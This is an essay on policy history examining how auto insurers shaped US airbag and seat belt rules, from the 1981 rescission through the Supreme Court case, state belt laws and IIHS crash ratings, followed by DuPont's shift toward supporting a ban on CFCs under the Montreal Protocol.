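In *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (2004), Abeles, Burke and colleagues found that carmakers tended to overestimate the cost of airbags during the debate, sometimes intentionally, by assuming small production runs, and that government and advocacy groups often underestimated it.

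Adams rejected some of the evidence from both General Motors and the insurers. He dismissed a second General Motors study as a series of judgments by the company's own employees, and he rejected an IIHS analysis that favored airbags as too narrow. Edward Cole, a retired president of General Motors, had written to Haddon that only a mandate would get passive restraints started, and Haddon put the letter in the public record with Cole's permission. When Cole testified at Adams's hearings, he still favored passive restraints but said the industry needed six years. Adams allowed more time than Joan Claybrook, his NHTSA administrator, had recommended.

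After Adams announced the rule, insurers joined medical organizations, public interest groups and the United Automobile Workers in a committee to defend it in Congress. Every airbag supplier at the hearings except Eaton had also supported the standard. Congress let the rule stand, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 1979.

### The delay and rescission of 1981

When Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, American carmakers were losing large sums and asking for relief from regulation. In April NHTSA delayed the first deadline, for large cars, by a year. It also published a preliminary study of further changes to the standard that month, according to its list of regulatory analyses. In October it rescinded the passive restraint requirement, before the rule had applied to any car.

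NHTSA's *Final regulatory impact analysis* called the standard impracticable because its costs were high and its safety benefits, if any, were uncertain. In 1977, the agency had expected the standard to save thousands of lives each year. It changed its assessment because carmakers' plans had changed, and did not claim that airbags had become less effective. In 1977 it had assumed that carmakers would put airbags in about 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest, but by 1981 they planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent.

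Most of these belts would have a buckle that let the occupant detach them. NHTSA had required an emergency release in 1974 so that people could get out after a crash. But a driver who disliked an automatic belt could unfasten it once and leave it that way, and would then be no better protected than a driver who didn't wear an ordinary belt.

The insurers commissioned a cost-benefit analysis from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel Prize. He disagreed with NHTSA mainly over how many people would leave their automatic belts attached. Nordhaus expected belt use to rise by more than 5 percentage points, while NHTSA said it could not reliably predict an increase of even 5 points.

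By Coleman's figures, raising the use of lap and shoulder belts from 15 to 35 percent was worth another $1.3 billion a year, or about $65 million for each percentage point. NHTSA put the cost of the rule at about $1 billion. If that was the yearly cost of equipping new cars, automatic belts had to raise use by about 15 points to pay for themselves, or by fewer if Coleman's figures are adjusted for five years of high inflation. By this rough estimate, the rule would look wasteful if use rose by only 5 points but well worth its cost if use rose by 30.

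In cars already on the road, NHTSA had found that 34 percent of people in Volkswagen Rabbits with ordinary belts wore them, compared with 84 percent in Rabbits with automatic belts. In Chevrolet Chevettes built in 1980, the figures were 31 and 70 percent. These increases are far above any plausible break-even point, but a mandate would probably have achieved less. Many of the owners had chosen automatic belts, and the Rabbit's belts came with an interlock, which Congress had forbidden NHTSA to require. The 1980 Chevettes are better evidence because they had no interlock. Even half their increase would have made a mandate worth the cost on these figures.

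Both the insurers and the car companies were divided over the rescission. Allstate, which had led the campaign for the rule for a decade, would not lead the attack on the Reagan administration's decision. The airbag suppliers declined to back the mandate in 1981, although most of them had supported it four years earlier. Carmakers now planned to install belts, so the rule would have brought the suppliers few orders, and defending it risked annoying their only potential customers.

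Among the carmakers, Mercedes-Benz was ready to comply. It sold expensive cars, which made the price of an airbag easy to absorb, and Abeles and colleagues found that pioneers such as Mercedes later gained a reputation that helped their other marketing. But Mercedes had treated the airbag as a supplement to a good belt, and its readiness to comply does not show that it campaigned for the rule.

Volkswagen and Toyota urged NHTSA to rescind the standard. Volkswagen's choice is harder to explain, because it had sold hundreds of thousands of Rabbits with automatic belts and could have met much of the rule more easily than its rivals. That head start gave it a reason to defend the standard, but it had long preferred laws requiring people to wear belts, and the advantage was evidently too small, or too uncertain, to change its position.

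The insurers also tried Congress. In November 1981 Senator John Danforth introduced a bill to give manufacturers a $300 tax credit for each domestically built car with an airbag and impose a $300 tax on each car without one. In the Senate Committee on Finance's *Tax Credits for Installation of Airbags in Automobiles* (1982), congressional staff estimated that the measure would eventually cost the Treasury $2 billion a year. The witnesses included Haddon, the National Association of Independent Insurers and the insurer USAA, alongside Claybrook and the Center for Auto Safety. The committee also printed a statement by Nordhaus. The airbag makers' trade association sent a letter, so the suppliers had abandoned the mandate but not airbags. The bill would have rewarded airbags directly, which a passive restraint rule no longer did, but it never became law.

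### Why State Farm sued

With Allstate unwilling to lead, State Farm sued NHTSA, joined by the National Association of Independent Insurers. State Farm was the country's largest auto insurer, so it stood to save the most if cars became safer. If Nationwide's estimate was right, airbags would save an insurer $32.5 million a year for every million cars it covered, at least until premiums came down. State Farm was also a mutual, owned by the policyholders who would benefit when premiums fell.

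State Farm had had those interests for years without leading the campaign, and its general counsel still had to persuade the chief executive to sue. Suing was a large step for a company that had been too cautious to promise a discount, since it meant opposing a new administration that much of American business supported. But in court, State Farm had to show only that NHTSA had not given good enough reasons for dropping the rule. It did not have to predict its claims, as it would have to offer a discount.

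The carmakers argued that courts should treat the rescission like a decision not to regulate, which judges rarely overturn. The insurers replied that NHTSA had reversed an existing standard and had to justify the change from the evidence before it. They attacked NHTSA's prediction about belt use and its failure to consider stronger versions of the rule. If detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA could have required airbags or belts that people could not permanently detach.

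In June 1982 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the insurers, holding that the rescission was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the agency had not reasonably explained it. The judges found that NHTSA lacked evidence that automatic belts would fail to increase seat belt use. They also found that it had not properly considered belts that stayed attached and had not considered an airbag requirement at all.

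The government and the carmakers appealed. Lloyd Cutler, who had negotiated the 1966 Act for the manufacturers, argued their case in the Supreme Court. On June 24, 1983, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, all nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags. The agency had earlier found that airbags saved lives at an acceptable cost. The Court reasoned that if carmakers had chosen a less effective device, that might justify disallowing the device, but it did not justify abandoning the whole standard.

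The justices split five to four over detachable belts. The majority thought NHTSA had overlooked people who buckled up only occasionally. These people had to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but they might well leave an automatic belt attached, since it keeps working until someone disconnects it. The four dissenters thought NHTSA had adequately explained its doubts about belt use. They added that a new administration may weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one, as long as it stays within the law.

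The Court told NHTSA to reconsider the 1977 standard, but it did not order the agency to require airbags or rule that the standard was worth its cost. NHTSA suspended the standard for a year while it reconsidered, and the Reagan administration announced a new decision in 1984.

### Could advocates have won without the insurers?

The winning argument required no knowledge that only insurers had. NHTSA's files contained the earlier findings about airbags and the belt-use figures for Rabbits and Chevettes, and a good lawyer for the Center for Auto Safety could have pointed out that the agency had ignored the obvious alternative. Advocates also had Claybrook, who had run NHTSA until the change of administration and knew the subject as well as anyone.

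They probably would have had standing to sue as well. In 1986 the same appeals court allowed the Center for Auto Safety and other groups to challenge NHTSA's fuel economy standards, because their members would have fewer efficient cars to choose from. A similar argument about cars with airbags might have worked in 1981. An insurer still had a stronger claim to standing because of its claims costs, and this advantage became more important as courts grew stricter. In 2008 the appeals court dismissed a challenge by Public Citizen, another group founded by Nader, to NHTSA's standard for tire-pressure warnings, because the group had not shown that its members faced a large enough increase in risk.

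The insurers' money is a stronger reason to credit them. The case took about a year and a half and went to the Supreme Court, against both the federal government and the carmakers' trade association. State Farm could pay for that without seeking donations. State Farm was also harder to dismiss than Nader, who had attacked transportation secretaries of both parties, sometimes personally. It is impossible to measure how much that affected the judges, and it may not have affected them at all.

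The insurers' earlier work probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuit. The Supreme Court could fault NHTSA for ignoring airbags because Coleman and Adams had both found that airbags worked, and insurers had spent years supplying test films, crash analyses and cars to support that conclusion. Insurers had also helped to stop Congress from banning the mandate in 1974. But regulators had plenty of their own evidence, and Adams and Claybrook wanted the rule whatever insurers said. Advocates could plausibly have won the airbag argument in court without the insurers, since even the dissenting justices accepted it, but it is much less certain that they could have preserved the rule until then.

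## Seat belt laws, the 1984 compromise and crash ratings

The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling left the decision on the passive restraint rule to Elizabeth Dole, President Reagan's new transportation secretary. Her general counsel, James Burnley, believed the ruling had made it very hard to abandon the rule a second time. But the White House was skeptical of regulation, and carmakers wanted states to require people to wear the seat belts already in their cars, which only about one person in eight wore.

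In August 1983, nine insurance representatives, including officials from State Farm and Allstate, told NHTSA that they would explore their legal options if it did not require passive restraints as soon as possible. But State Farm still refused to offer discounts for airbags. At a hearing that December, an NHTSA official asked why the agency should act on data that the company considered too thin to justify a discount. State Farm replied that other insurers were offering discounts.

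### A rule that seat belt laws could cancel

Dole announced her decision on July 11, 1984. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) required passive restraints in every new car from September 1989, unless states with at least two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws first. Carmakers had to install the restraints in 10 percent of their new cars from September 1986, then in 25 percent and 40 percent over the next two years.

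States had until April 1, 1989. According to Albaum, a state's law counted only if, among other things, it set a fine of at least $25, excused people only for medical reasons, and let courts reduce the damages of crash victims who had not worn belts.

Dole's department estimated how many more deaths each approach would prevent every year, compared with the existing level of belt use.

| Approach | Extra deaths prevented per year |
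|---|---|
| Airbags in all cars, 12.5% also wear lap belts | 6,670 |
| Automatic belts in all cars, 20% use | 750 |
| Automatic belts in all cars, 70% use | 6,270 |
| Belt laws in all states, 40% use | 3,220 |
| Belt laws in all states, 70% use | 6,720 |

On these figures, belt laws could match airbags if 70 percent of people buckled up. They would also cost far less and work immediately in cars already on the road, whereas airbags would spread only as people replaced their cars. But the department forecast, based on other countries' experience, that laws would at least double or triple belt use. Tripling would raise use only to about 38 percent, and at roughly that level belt laws would prevent half as many deaths as airbags. The two-thirds threshold also meant that as many as a third of Americans could end up with neither a belt law nor passive restraints.

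Dole wanted some airbags on the road because people could easily disable automatic belts. During the phase-in, she let carmakers count a car as one and a half cars if it had a driver's airbag and automatic protection for the front passenger.

### How insurers kept belt laws from ending the rule

Carmakers founded Traffic Safety Now to campaign for belt laws state by state. They had said for years that they preferred such laws, but now each new law could help free them from the cost of passive restraints. Nader, in *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags*, claimed that General Motors' chairman, Roger Smith, privately boasted that he would win over enough states within a year. Nader was hostile to General Motors, but the motive he described followed directly from Dole's rule. The carmakers' money also mattered more because Congress provided little. Dole had announced a $40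 million program to promote belts and belt laws, half of it to come from private sources, but Congress authorized only about $7.5 million.

A belt law would reduce insurers' injury claims almost immediately, but laws in just the 16 most populous states could end the airbag rule. Insurers and consumer groups called the provision that allowed this the "trapdoor". Opposing belt laws would have meant fighting a measure that saved lives and money, so insurers supported laws that failed at least one of Dole's conditions. Charles Hurley of the National Safety Council said openly that his organization would seek laws with wording that showed they were not meant to overturn the federal rule.

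| State | Provision that helped to protect the airbag rule |
|---|---|
| New York | Maximum fine of $50, with no $25 minimum |
| New Jersey | Maximum fine of $20 |
| Illinois | Courts could not reduce damages for people who had not worn belts |
| Massachusetts | New cars in the state would need automatic protection if the federal rule ended |
| California | Same as Massachusetts, and the belt law would lapse if the department counted it |

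The Los Angeles Times' *$36 Million Buys Clout in the Capitol* (1985) reported that the Association of California Insurance Companies spent more than $280,000 on its successful campaign for the California law. A partner at Arnold and Porter, which represented State Farm, said the firm's lawyers brought the self-cancelling clause into the negotiations.

State Farm also went back to court almost immediately, with support from other insurers, health organizations and two states. Allstate had already told the department that belt laws should not replace passive restraints. IIHS asked the department to declare that New York's law did not qualify, but the department would not rule on any state's law.

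In *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Dole*, the insurers argued that the department had no power to hand its decision to the states. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in September 1986 that the challenge was premature, because Dole had not yet cancelled anything. Although State Farm lost, it gained much of the protection it wanted, because the judges noted that belt laws in states with half the population apparently failed Dole's conditions and said the insurers could return to court if she relaxed them.

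Because the department would not say which laws counted, carmakers could not be sure of escaping the rule. The first deadline was September 1986, so they had to start installing passive restraints while still lobbying. In April 1989 too few Americans lived in states with qualifying laws, so the rule took full effect that September. Albaum found no clear evidence of whether Dole had expected this.

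### Ford's deal with the insurers

By then insurers and Ford had begun to cooperate. In June 1986 Ford asked NHTSA to let carmakers keep meeting the rule with an airbag for the driver and an ordinary belt for the front passenger. Ford said it had too few engineers to both redesign all its cars and solve the problems of passenger airbags, particularly the danger to children sitting too close.

Before filing the petition, Ford took its case to IIHS, whose board of insurance and trade association executives agreed to support it for a limited period. Joan Claybrook, by then at Public Citizen, and Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety thought Ford was exaggerating the difficulties. NHTSA sided with Ford in March 1987 and adopted the time limit IIHS had suggested, which gave carmakers until September 1993.

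Carmakers sold about 500,000 cars with driver's airbags in the 1989 model year and more than 2.3 million in 1990. News reports of drivers walking away from bad crashes increased demand. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars and light trucks, and by then neither IIHS nor the insurance industry thought it necessary to take a position on the bill. Abeles and colleagues found that carmakers passed most of the cost on to buyers with little effect on sales, so their fear that airbags would hurt their business proved largely unfounded.

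### Belt use before and after the laws

In NHTSA's surveys of 19 cities, the share of drivers wearing belts rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 42 percent in 1987 and 51 percent in 1991. Albaum attributes the increase to both belt laws and automatic belts. The laws probably account for most of the early rise, since by the summer of 1987 the federal rule had required passive restraints in only a tenth of one year's new cars. In national surveys, belt use was 58 percent in 1994 and 79 percent in 2003.

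Stronger laws would probably have done more. Most early laws allowed only secondary enforcement, where police can ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason. IIHS found higher belt use in states with primary enforcement, where police can stop a driver for not wearing a belt. In 2005, Insurance Journal's *Senate Backs Linking Federal Safety Funds to States’ Seat Belt Laws* reported that only 21 states had primary laws, while 28 still had secondary ones.

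Insurers may bear some of the blame. Albaum, who was on their side, says that insurers and consumer groups helped produce laws with weak enforcement. Burnley later said their strategy had dismayed him, because Dole's conditions were meant to make the laws enforceable. The department estimated that each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 117 lives a year. If the insurers' tactics kept belt use 5 points lower, nearly 600 more people died each year as a result.

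That calculation is probably too harsh. Dole's conditions did not forbid secondary enforcement, so insurers did not need it to protect the airbag rule. Belt laws were also unpopular enough that Nebraska and Massachusetts had repealed theirs by the end of 1986.

### Did drivers get the savings?

If more people wore belts, insurers would pay less for injuries, and drivers could reasonably expect lower premiums. In 1989, Alaska legislators tried to guarantee this by including a mandatory rate cut in a belt bill. The National Association of Independent Insurers (NAII), which had joined State Farm's 1981 lawsuit, supported the belt requirement but strongly opposed the cut. NAII (1989) called the reduction arbitrary and said the law already required insurers to base rates on their losses, which depended on medical costs and the design of new cars as well as belt use.

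This was a reasonable argument, since rising medical costs could easily cancel out the savings from belts. It was also convenient for insurers, who had quoted forecasts of savings when they wanted airbags but objected when legislators tried to hold them to one.

Insurers did offer discounts for safety equipment. In 1986 Nationwide took 40 percent off premiums for occupant injuries if a car had full front airbags, and 10 percent if it had automatic belts. State Farm finally promised discounts in 1988, of 20 percent for a driver's airbag and 10 percent for automatic belts. These discounts were partly a gamble, since insurance data that year showed no real difference in injury costs for cars with airbags, according to Albaum. Someone who started wearing an ordinary belt received no discount under these offers. That driver would pay less only if lower claims reduced everyone's rates, and such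 a reduction is hard to detect because medical prices, repair costs and lawsuits also affect premiums.

### Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety

In 1988 insurers lost a bitter referendum in California that brought tighter regulation of their industry. An opinion article published by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, says some insurance executives then wanted to improve their reputation with customers and agreed to pay for a safety group. The group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, formed in 1989 with consumer leaders and insurance representatives on its board. Its first supporters included State Farm, Allstate, Nationwide and Liberty Mutual.

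The group lobbies for state and federal safety laws on a budget of about $2.5 million a year. A 2020 evaluation by the Pacific Institute for Research and Evaluation, which the article summarizes, found that Advocates had contributed to 444 state laws and saved insurers $773 billion since 1990. That would be about $10,000 for every dollar in the budget. The figure is believable only as the total effect of laws that many other people also worked for, and it is little help in estimating what would have happened without Advocates.

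The article describes it as puzzling that two large insurers, Geico and Progressive, do not contribute. A simple explanation, from Olson's theory of collective action, is that they benefit from safer roads whether or not they pay.

### How crash ratings change cars without a rule

IIHS opened its own crash-test center in 1992 and began publishing ratings in 1995. The first ratings used a frontal offset test, in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. Less of the car's structure absorbs the crash, so the space around the driver is more likely to collapse.

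IIHS tests competing models in the same way and publishes the results for each one. Buyers can then avoid cars with poor ratings, which gives manufacturers a reason to redesign them. Once most cars do well, IIHS introduces a harder test. It needs no law to do this, and carmakers cannot ask a court to overturn a rating as they could a federal standard. Ratings only work if buyers care about safety, but the demand for airbags had just shown that many did.

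About half of the vehicles in the first offset tests were rated marginal or poor, the two lowest ratings. According to IIHS, scores improved quickly, and virtually all vehicles have earned a good rating in that test since the 2013 model year. When IIHS introduced a test in which a smaller part of the front hits the barrier, most vehicles did badly at first. Carmakers then improved the driver's side, and IIHS added a passenger-side test to encourage the same protection there. Manufacturers were evidently designing for the tests, so ratings mainly improve the kinds of protection they test.

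Good ratings don't show how many lives the program saved, because belt use, airbags and other equipment changed during the same years. IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, have measured the effects of some individual features more directly. The affiliate found that electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, reduced overall collision losses by 15 to 17 percent. More carmakers adopted it, and the government later made it mandatory. In 2003, before any rule required side airbags, IIHS found that those protecting the head and torso reduced drivers' risk of death in driver-side crashes by 45 percent.

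### The people killed by airbags

Carmakers had warned since the early 1970s that an inflating airbag could injure a child too close to it. But once buyers wanted airbags, no carmaker used that danger as a reason to hold back passenger airbags.

In 1992 the carmakers' trade association asked NHTSA to require a label warning that airbags could seriously injure or kill someone very close to the steering wheel. IIHS opposed the request, arguing that sitting that close was dangerous in any crash and that the association had not shown a need for the warning. The following year IIHS reported five or six driver deaths and two child deaths, and said the evidence warranted "Concern, Not Alarm". IIHS was right that nearly all airbag injuries were minor, but it should not have resisted a cheap warning about a danger that carmakers had described for two decades.

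By June 1998, NHTSA had investigated crashes, mainly at low speed, in which airbags killed 40 drivers and 65 passengers. Thirty of the drivers were women, many of them short. Sixty-one of the passengers were infants or children, most of them either unrestrained or in rear-facing seats in front of the airbag.

The federal test was partly responsible. It required an airbag to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-per-hour crash, so airbags had to inflate with great force, which made them more dangerous for small people sitting close to them. The test put into practice what Haddon and the insurers had long argued, that cars should protect people who did nothing to protect themselves.

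IIHS published evidence against its own cause. In September 1996 it released the first evaluation of passenger airbags, which found that they reduced front passenger deaths by 11 percent overall. But among children under 10, deaths in frontal crashes were 33 percent higher than expected. When NHTSA published similar results a month later, it left its estimate of the increased risk to children out of the press release.

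Carmakers, insurers, airbag suppliers and safety groups had already joined the government in a campaign that May, pledging $10 million. They urged parents to put children in the back seat and lobbied for primary belt laws. Carmakers and IIHS also asked NHTSA to allow less forceful airbags. The agency agreed in March 1997, although it feared that more unbelted adults might die.

The heads of major insurers and car companies wrote jointly to oppose letting owners have their airbags disconnected on demand. Brian O'Neill, the president of IIHS, disagreed because he thought public pressure might force the repeal of the airbag requirement if owners didn't have this option. NHTSA eventually allowed on-off switches for people in certain risk groups.

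Insurers now opposed some of their oldest allies. Public Citizen and the Center for Auto Safety wanted NHTSA to restore the 30-mile-per-hour test for unbelted dummies, while insurers and carmakers wanted 25. A crash at 30 involves 44 percent more energy than one at 25, because energy rises with the square of speed. IIHS feared that carmakers would have to make airbags more forceful again to pass the faster test. NHTSA chose 25 in 2000. Airbags killed 53 people in 1997 and 6 in 2002, and the less forceful designs protected adults about as well as the old ones.

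### Lives saved

NHTSA estimated that by January 2004 airbags had saved 11,347 drivers and 2,620 front passengers, most of them after March 1997, at a rate of roughly 1,800 a year. But airbags were much less effective than insurers had expected. In 1983 IIHS said they should reduce deaths by at least 35 percent. In 2001 NHTSA put the reduction at 14 percent for drivers who relied on an airbag alone, and at 51 percent for those who also wore a lap and shoulder belt.

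The rise in belt use probably saved more people than airbags did. Dole's department had predicted that 70 percent use would prevent about 6,700 more deaths a year than use at the 1984 level, and use reached 71 percent in 2000. The true number was probably lower, since the people most likely to have fatal crashes were also less likely to buckle up. But even half the predicted number would be well above the yearly figure for airbags. Carmakers were right that belt laws could save many lives, but most states passed those laws only after the airbag rule gave carmakers a strong reason to campaign for them.

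## DuPont and the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They don't burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronic parts. In 1974 the University of California chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it can cause skin cancer and damage crops. DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon, was the largest producer. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air*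 (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

After opposing restrictions for more than a decade, DuPont ended up supporting a ban on its own products, whereas the auto insurers had campaigned for rules on other companies' products.

### DuPont's three positions, 1974 to 1988

DuPont promised in 1974 to stop making CFCs if scientists ever proved them harmful, according to *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019). It then argued for years that scientists had not done so. It asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for research it was helping to fund, and warned that businesses connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Greenpeace's hostile history of the company, *Du Pont*, cites a July 1975 trade magazine in which the chairman called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale".

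Consumers began turning away from CFC sprays before governments banned them. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States and several other countries banned nonessential CFC aerosols in 1978, according to the White House's *Stratospheric Ozone*. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed restricting other uses in 1980, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of producers and users. The threat of new rules soon passed, because the Reagan administration had little interest in them and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent.

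In 1985 British scientists reported a steep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". By then, growing sales of the ozone-destroying chemicals for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol market. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began modeling what would happen if production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers agreed that the world should hold production at its existing level, and in September DuPont announced its support for international limits. According to the environmental writer Peter Montague, a company spokesman said the new evidence was the reason.

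In 1986 DuPont was still leading American industry, and the producers who disagreed were mainly European. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont first worked to persuade its allies in the Alliance, then waited for the Alliance to announce a new position before revealing its own. Falkner therefore overstates the break in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* by writing that DuPont single-handedly destroyed the industry's united front that year.

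The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required a 50 percent cut in production of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty, although it still said publicly that the science justified only a limit on production, not an immediate reduction. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to end production within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years.

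In February 1988 a group of senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. The company refused, saying the evidence did not justify severe cuts. Then, on March 15, an international scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed advised the head of the Freon division to curtail production, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. This time it did not wait for its allies, many of whom owned expensive equipment that ran on CFCs and worried about where they would get supplies.

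### What DuPont stood to gain

CFCs brought DuPont about $600 million a year, which Falkner puts at only 2 percent of the company's revenue in 1987. They were also not very profitable. The loss of the aerosol market had left American producers with excess capacity, and CFC prices rose no faster than inflation for over a decade. In the early 1980s, DuPont's after-tax operating income from CFCs was about 3 percent of sales. At that margin, $600 million of sales would earn $18 million.

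DuPont had identified several possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were either too toxic or too expensive. Estimates of its spending on them start at $3 million or $4 million a year, while Falkner gives a total of $70 million for the second half of the decade. DuPont stopped the work in the early 1980s. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, explained that substitutes could never compete with CFCs because they cost more. This was a fair description of the market, since a refrigerator maker that paid extra for a safer coolant would receive almost none of the benefit. No substitute would sell widely until governments restricted CFCs.

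A cap on production discourages companies from designing products around CFCs, since the supply may run out. After the treaty, DuPont held down its CFC prices to keep its customers, apparently because it cared more about selling substitutes than about charging more for scarce CFCs. Congress later took some of the extra profit from the scarcity with a windfall tax.

Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were projected to cost five to ten times as much as the two most common CFCs. Most buyers could afford this. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs, a coolant that costs ten times as much adds $18, or less than 4 percent, to its cost. The new chemicals also required difficult engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, so few companies could make them and profit margins would probably be higher. Joseph Glas, the director of DuPont's Freon division, wrote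 in 1986 that the company had reviewed its earlier work on substitutes and would share its assessment with the EPA and customers. According to Grey (2017), in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, Glas later said that regulation was about to eliminate 70 percent of a $3 billion world market, creating "tremendous market potential".

DuPont also had to consider its European rivals. US producers had lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the American aerosol restrictions, while Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for sprays. Another purely American rule could have had the same effect. DuPont therefore wanted a treaty, and its support depended on assurances from US negotiators that the terms would not favor European producers.

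A treaty may have hurt European producers more than DuPont. Spray makers could replace CFCs with cheap hydrocarbons, so ICI and Atochem risked losing those customers altogether. DuPont's refrigeration customers needed something much more like a CFC, and DuPont hoped to sell it to them. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough, and at first they accepted only limits that left room for growth. DuPont's support for a treaty looks like an attempt to raise rivals' costs, but Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that all the large producers eventually gained from it, and that the main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, that could not make the substitutes.

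### A model of lobbying by the cleaner firm

Grey built a formal model, with DuPont as the leading example, to explain why a polluting firm might lobby for regulation. Two identical firms and a government play a game in three stages:

1. Each firm decides whether to pay a fixed sum for a technology that eliminates its pollution.
2. The government sets a tax on each unit of pollution. Each firm offers political donations that depend on the tax rate, and the government weighs the donations against public welfare.
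3. The firms produce and sell, and any firm that still pollutes pays the tax.

Grey solves the game backwards, because each firm decides whether to invest by predicting the tax and the profits that will follow. In the simplest version, buyers purchase the same total quantity at any price, and each firm's marginal cost rises as it produces more. Suppose one firm has become clean and the other has not. The tax makes the dirty firm cut its output, so the price rises and the clean firm takes over some of its sales. If *t* is the tax divided by the original price, and each firm earned 100 before the tax, their profits before donations and investment costs are:

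clean firm's profit = 100 × (1 + *t*/2)²

dirty firm's profit = 100 × (1 − *t*/2)²

These formulas hold until *t* reaches 2, when the dirty firm stops producing. The firms' combined profit is 200 + 50*t*², so a higher tax raises the clean firm's profit by more than it lowers the dirty firm's. The clean firm will therefore offer more for a tax increase than the dirty firm will offer to prevent it.

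A government that ignored donations would set the tax equal to the harm that each unit of pollution does. If a government gives donations a weight of λ relative to public welfare, the tax becomes the harm divided by (1 − λ). The table applies Grey's formulas to a product that does harm worth 1.2 times its original price.

| | Government ignores donations | Government gives donations a weight of 0.25 |
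|---|---|---|
| Tax divided by original price | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Clean firm's profit before donation and investment | 256 | 324 |
| Dirty firm's profit before donation | 16 | 4 |
| Clean firm's donation | 0 | 46 |
| Most a firm would pay to become clean | 156 | 178 |

The last row shows the clean firm's profit after its donation, minus the 100 it would earn if both firms stayed dirty. If the technology costs 165, neither firm will buy it just to avoid the tax. But if donations can raise the tax, one firm will invest, lobby and take 90 percent of the market. Its rival won't follow, because two clean firms would earn only 100 each, too little to cover the investment.

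In the model, identical firms can therefore end up on opposite sides of a rule. This is most likely when buyers hardly react to price, since a higher tax then doesn't shrink the market. Grey also finds that, when demand is sufficiently insensitive to price, the public is better off whenever lobbying leads a firm to invest when it otherwise wouldn't, even though the tax is higher than the harm justifies.

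The model's assumption about buyers fits refrigeration well. But in the model a firm invests before it lobbies, whereas DuPont had dropped its research on substitutes and revived it only in 1986, the year it began supporting limits. Falkner reports that its largest early spending came after the treaty, with more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. DuPont lobbied before it had a factory to protect, because it expected to be good at making substitutes. Its rivals did not stick with the old chemicals either. By 1989 DuPont was only a few months ahead of ICI in the race to sell the most important new refrigerant.

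The weight of 0.25 is also high compared with the estimate of about 0.02 that Grey cites from research on American trade policy. At that lower weight, becoming clean would be worth about 157 in the example instead of 156, so donations would almost never affect whether a firm invested. DuPont's influence probably came more from what it knew about substitutes, which the model leaves out.

Grey acknowledges that the model often predicts badly because most polluting industries stay united. He suggests that trade associations encourage their members to cooperate, that firms fear a later government will repeal the tax, and that the likely winners may be too small to lobby effectively.

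### Why did DuPont change its mind?

Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, emphasize profit. Their account explains well why DuPont could accept a treaty, but it is less convincing about why it did so when it did. In 1980, CFCs were already a poor business and DuPont knew of possible substitutes, yet it organized the opposition to the EPA's proposal. DuPont could argue that a rule covering only the United States would have helped its European rivals, but it did not campaign for an international rule either. The original CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, and company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision, so a popular version of the profit theory, that DuPont wanted a ban because its patents were running out, is almost certainly wrong.

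In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) gives most of the credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers. He argues that they influenced DuPont and the US government, whose decisions then changed the choices facing other companies and countries. Both of DuPont's reversals did follow new evidence, and its own scientists made the case inside the company. But managers had considered the finances two years before the 1988 decision, even if, as a DuPont manager told Congress, nobody discussed the financial effects during the week it was made.

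Other companies had access to the same evidence and reacted differently, which is a problem for this explanation. In 1986 scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine caused the ozone hole. Falkner points out that even the 1988 report was not conclusive and did not recommend any particular policy. Most industries that used CFCs kept defending the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise.

Fear of American regulation better explains the timing of the 1986 decision. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict domestic rules would come unless industry acted, and EPA officials were saying publicly that only an 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up. Congress also applied pressure. When Senator John Chafee asked at a May 1987 hearing whether his bills had helped to secure a strong treaty, Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, said they had. DuPont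 preferred a weaker treaty to a stricter American law, so its support was partly strategic.

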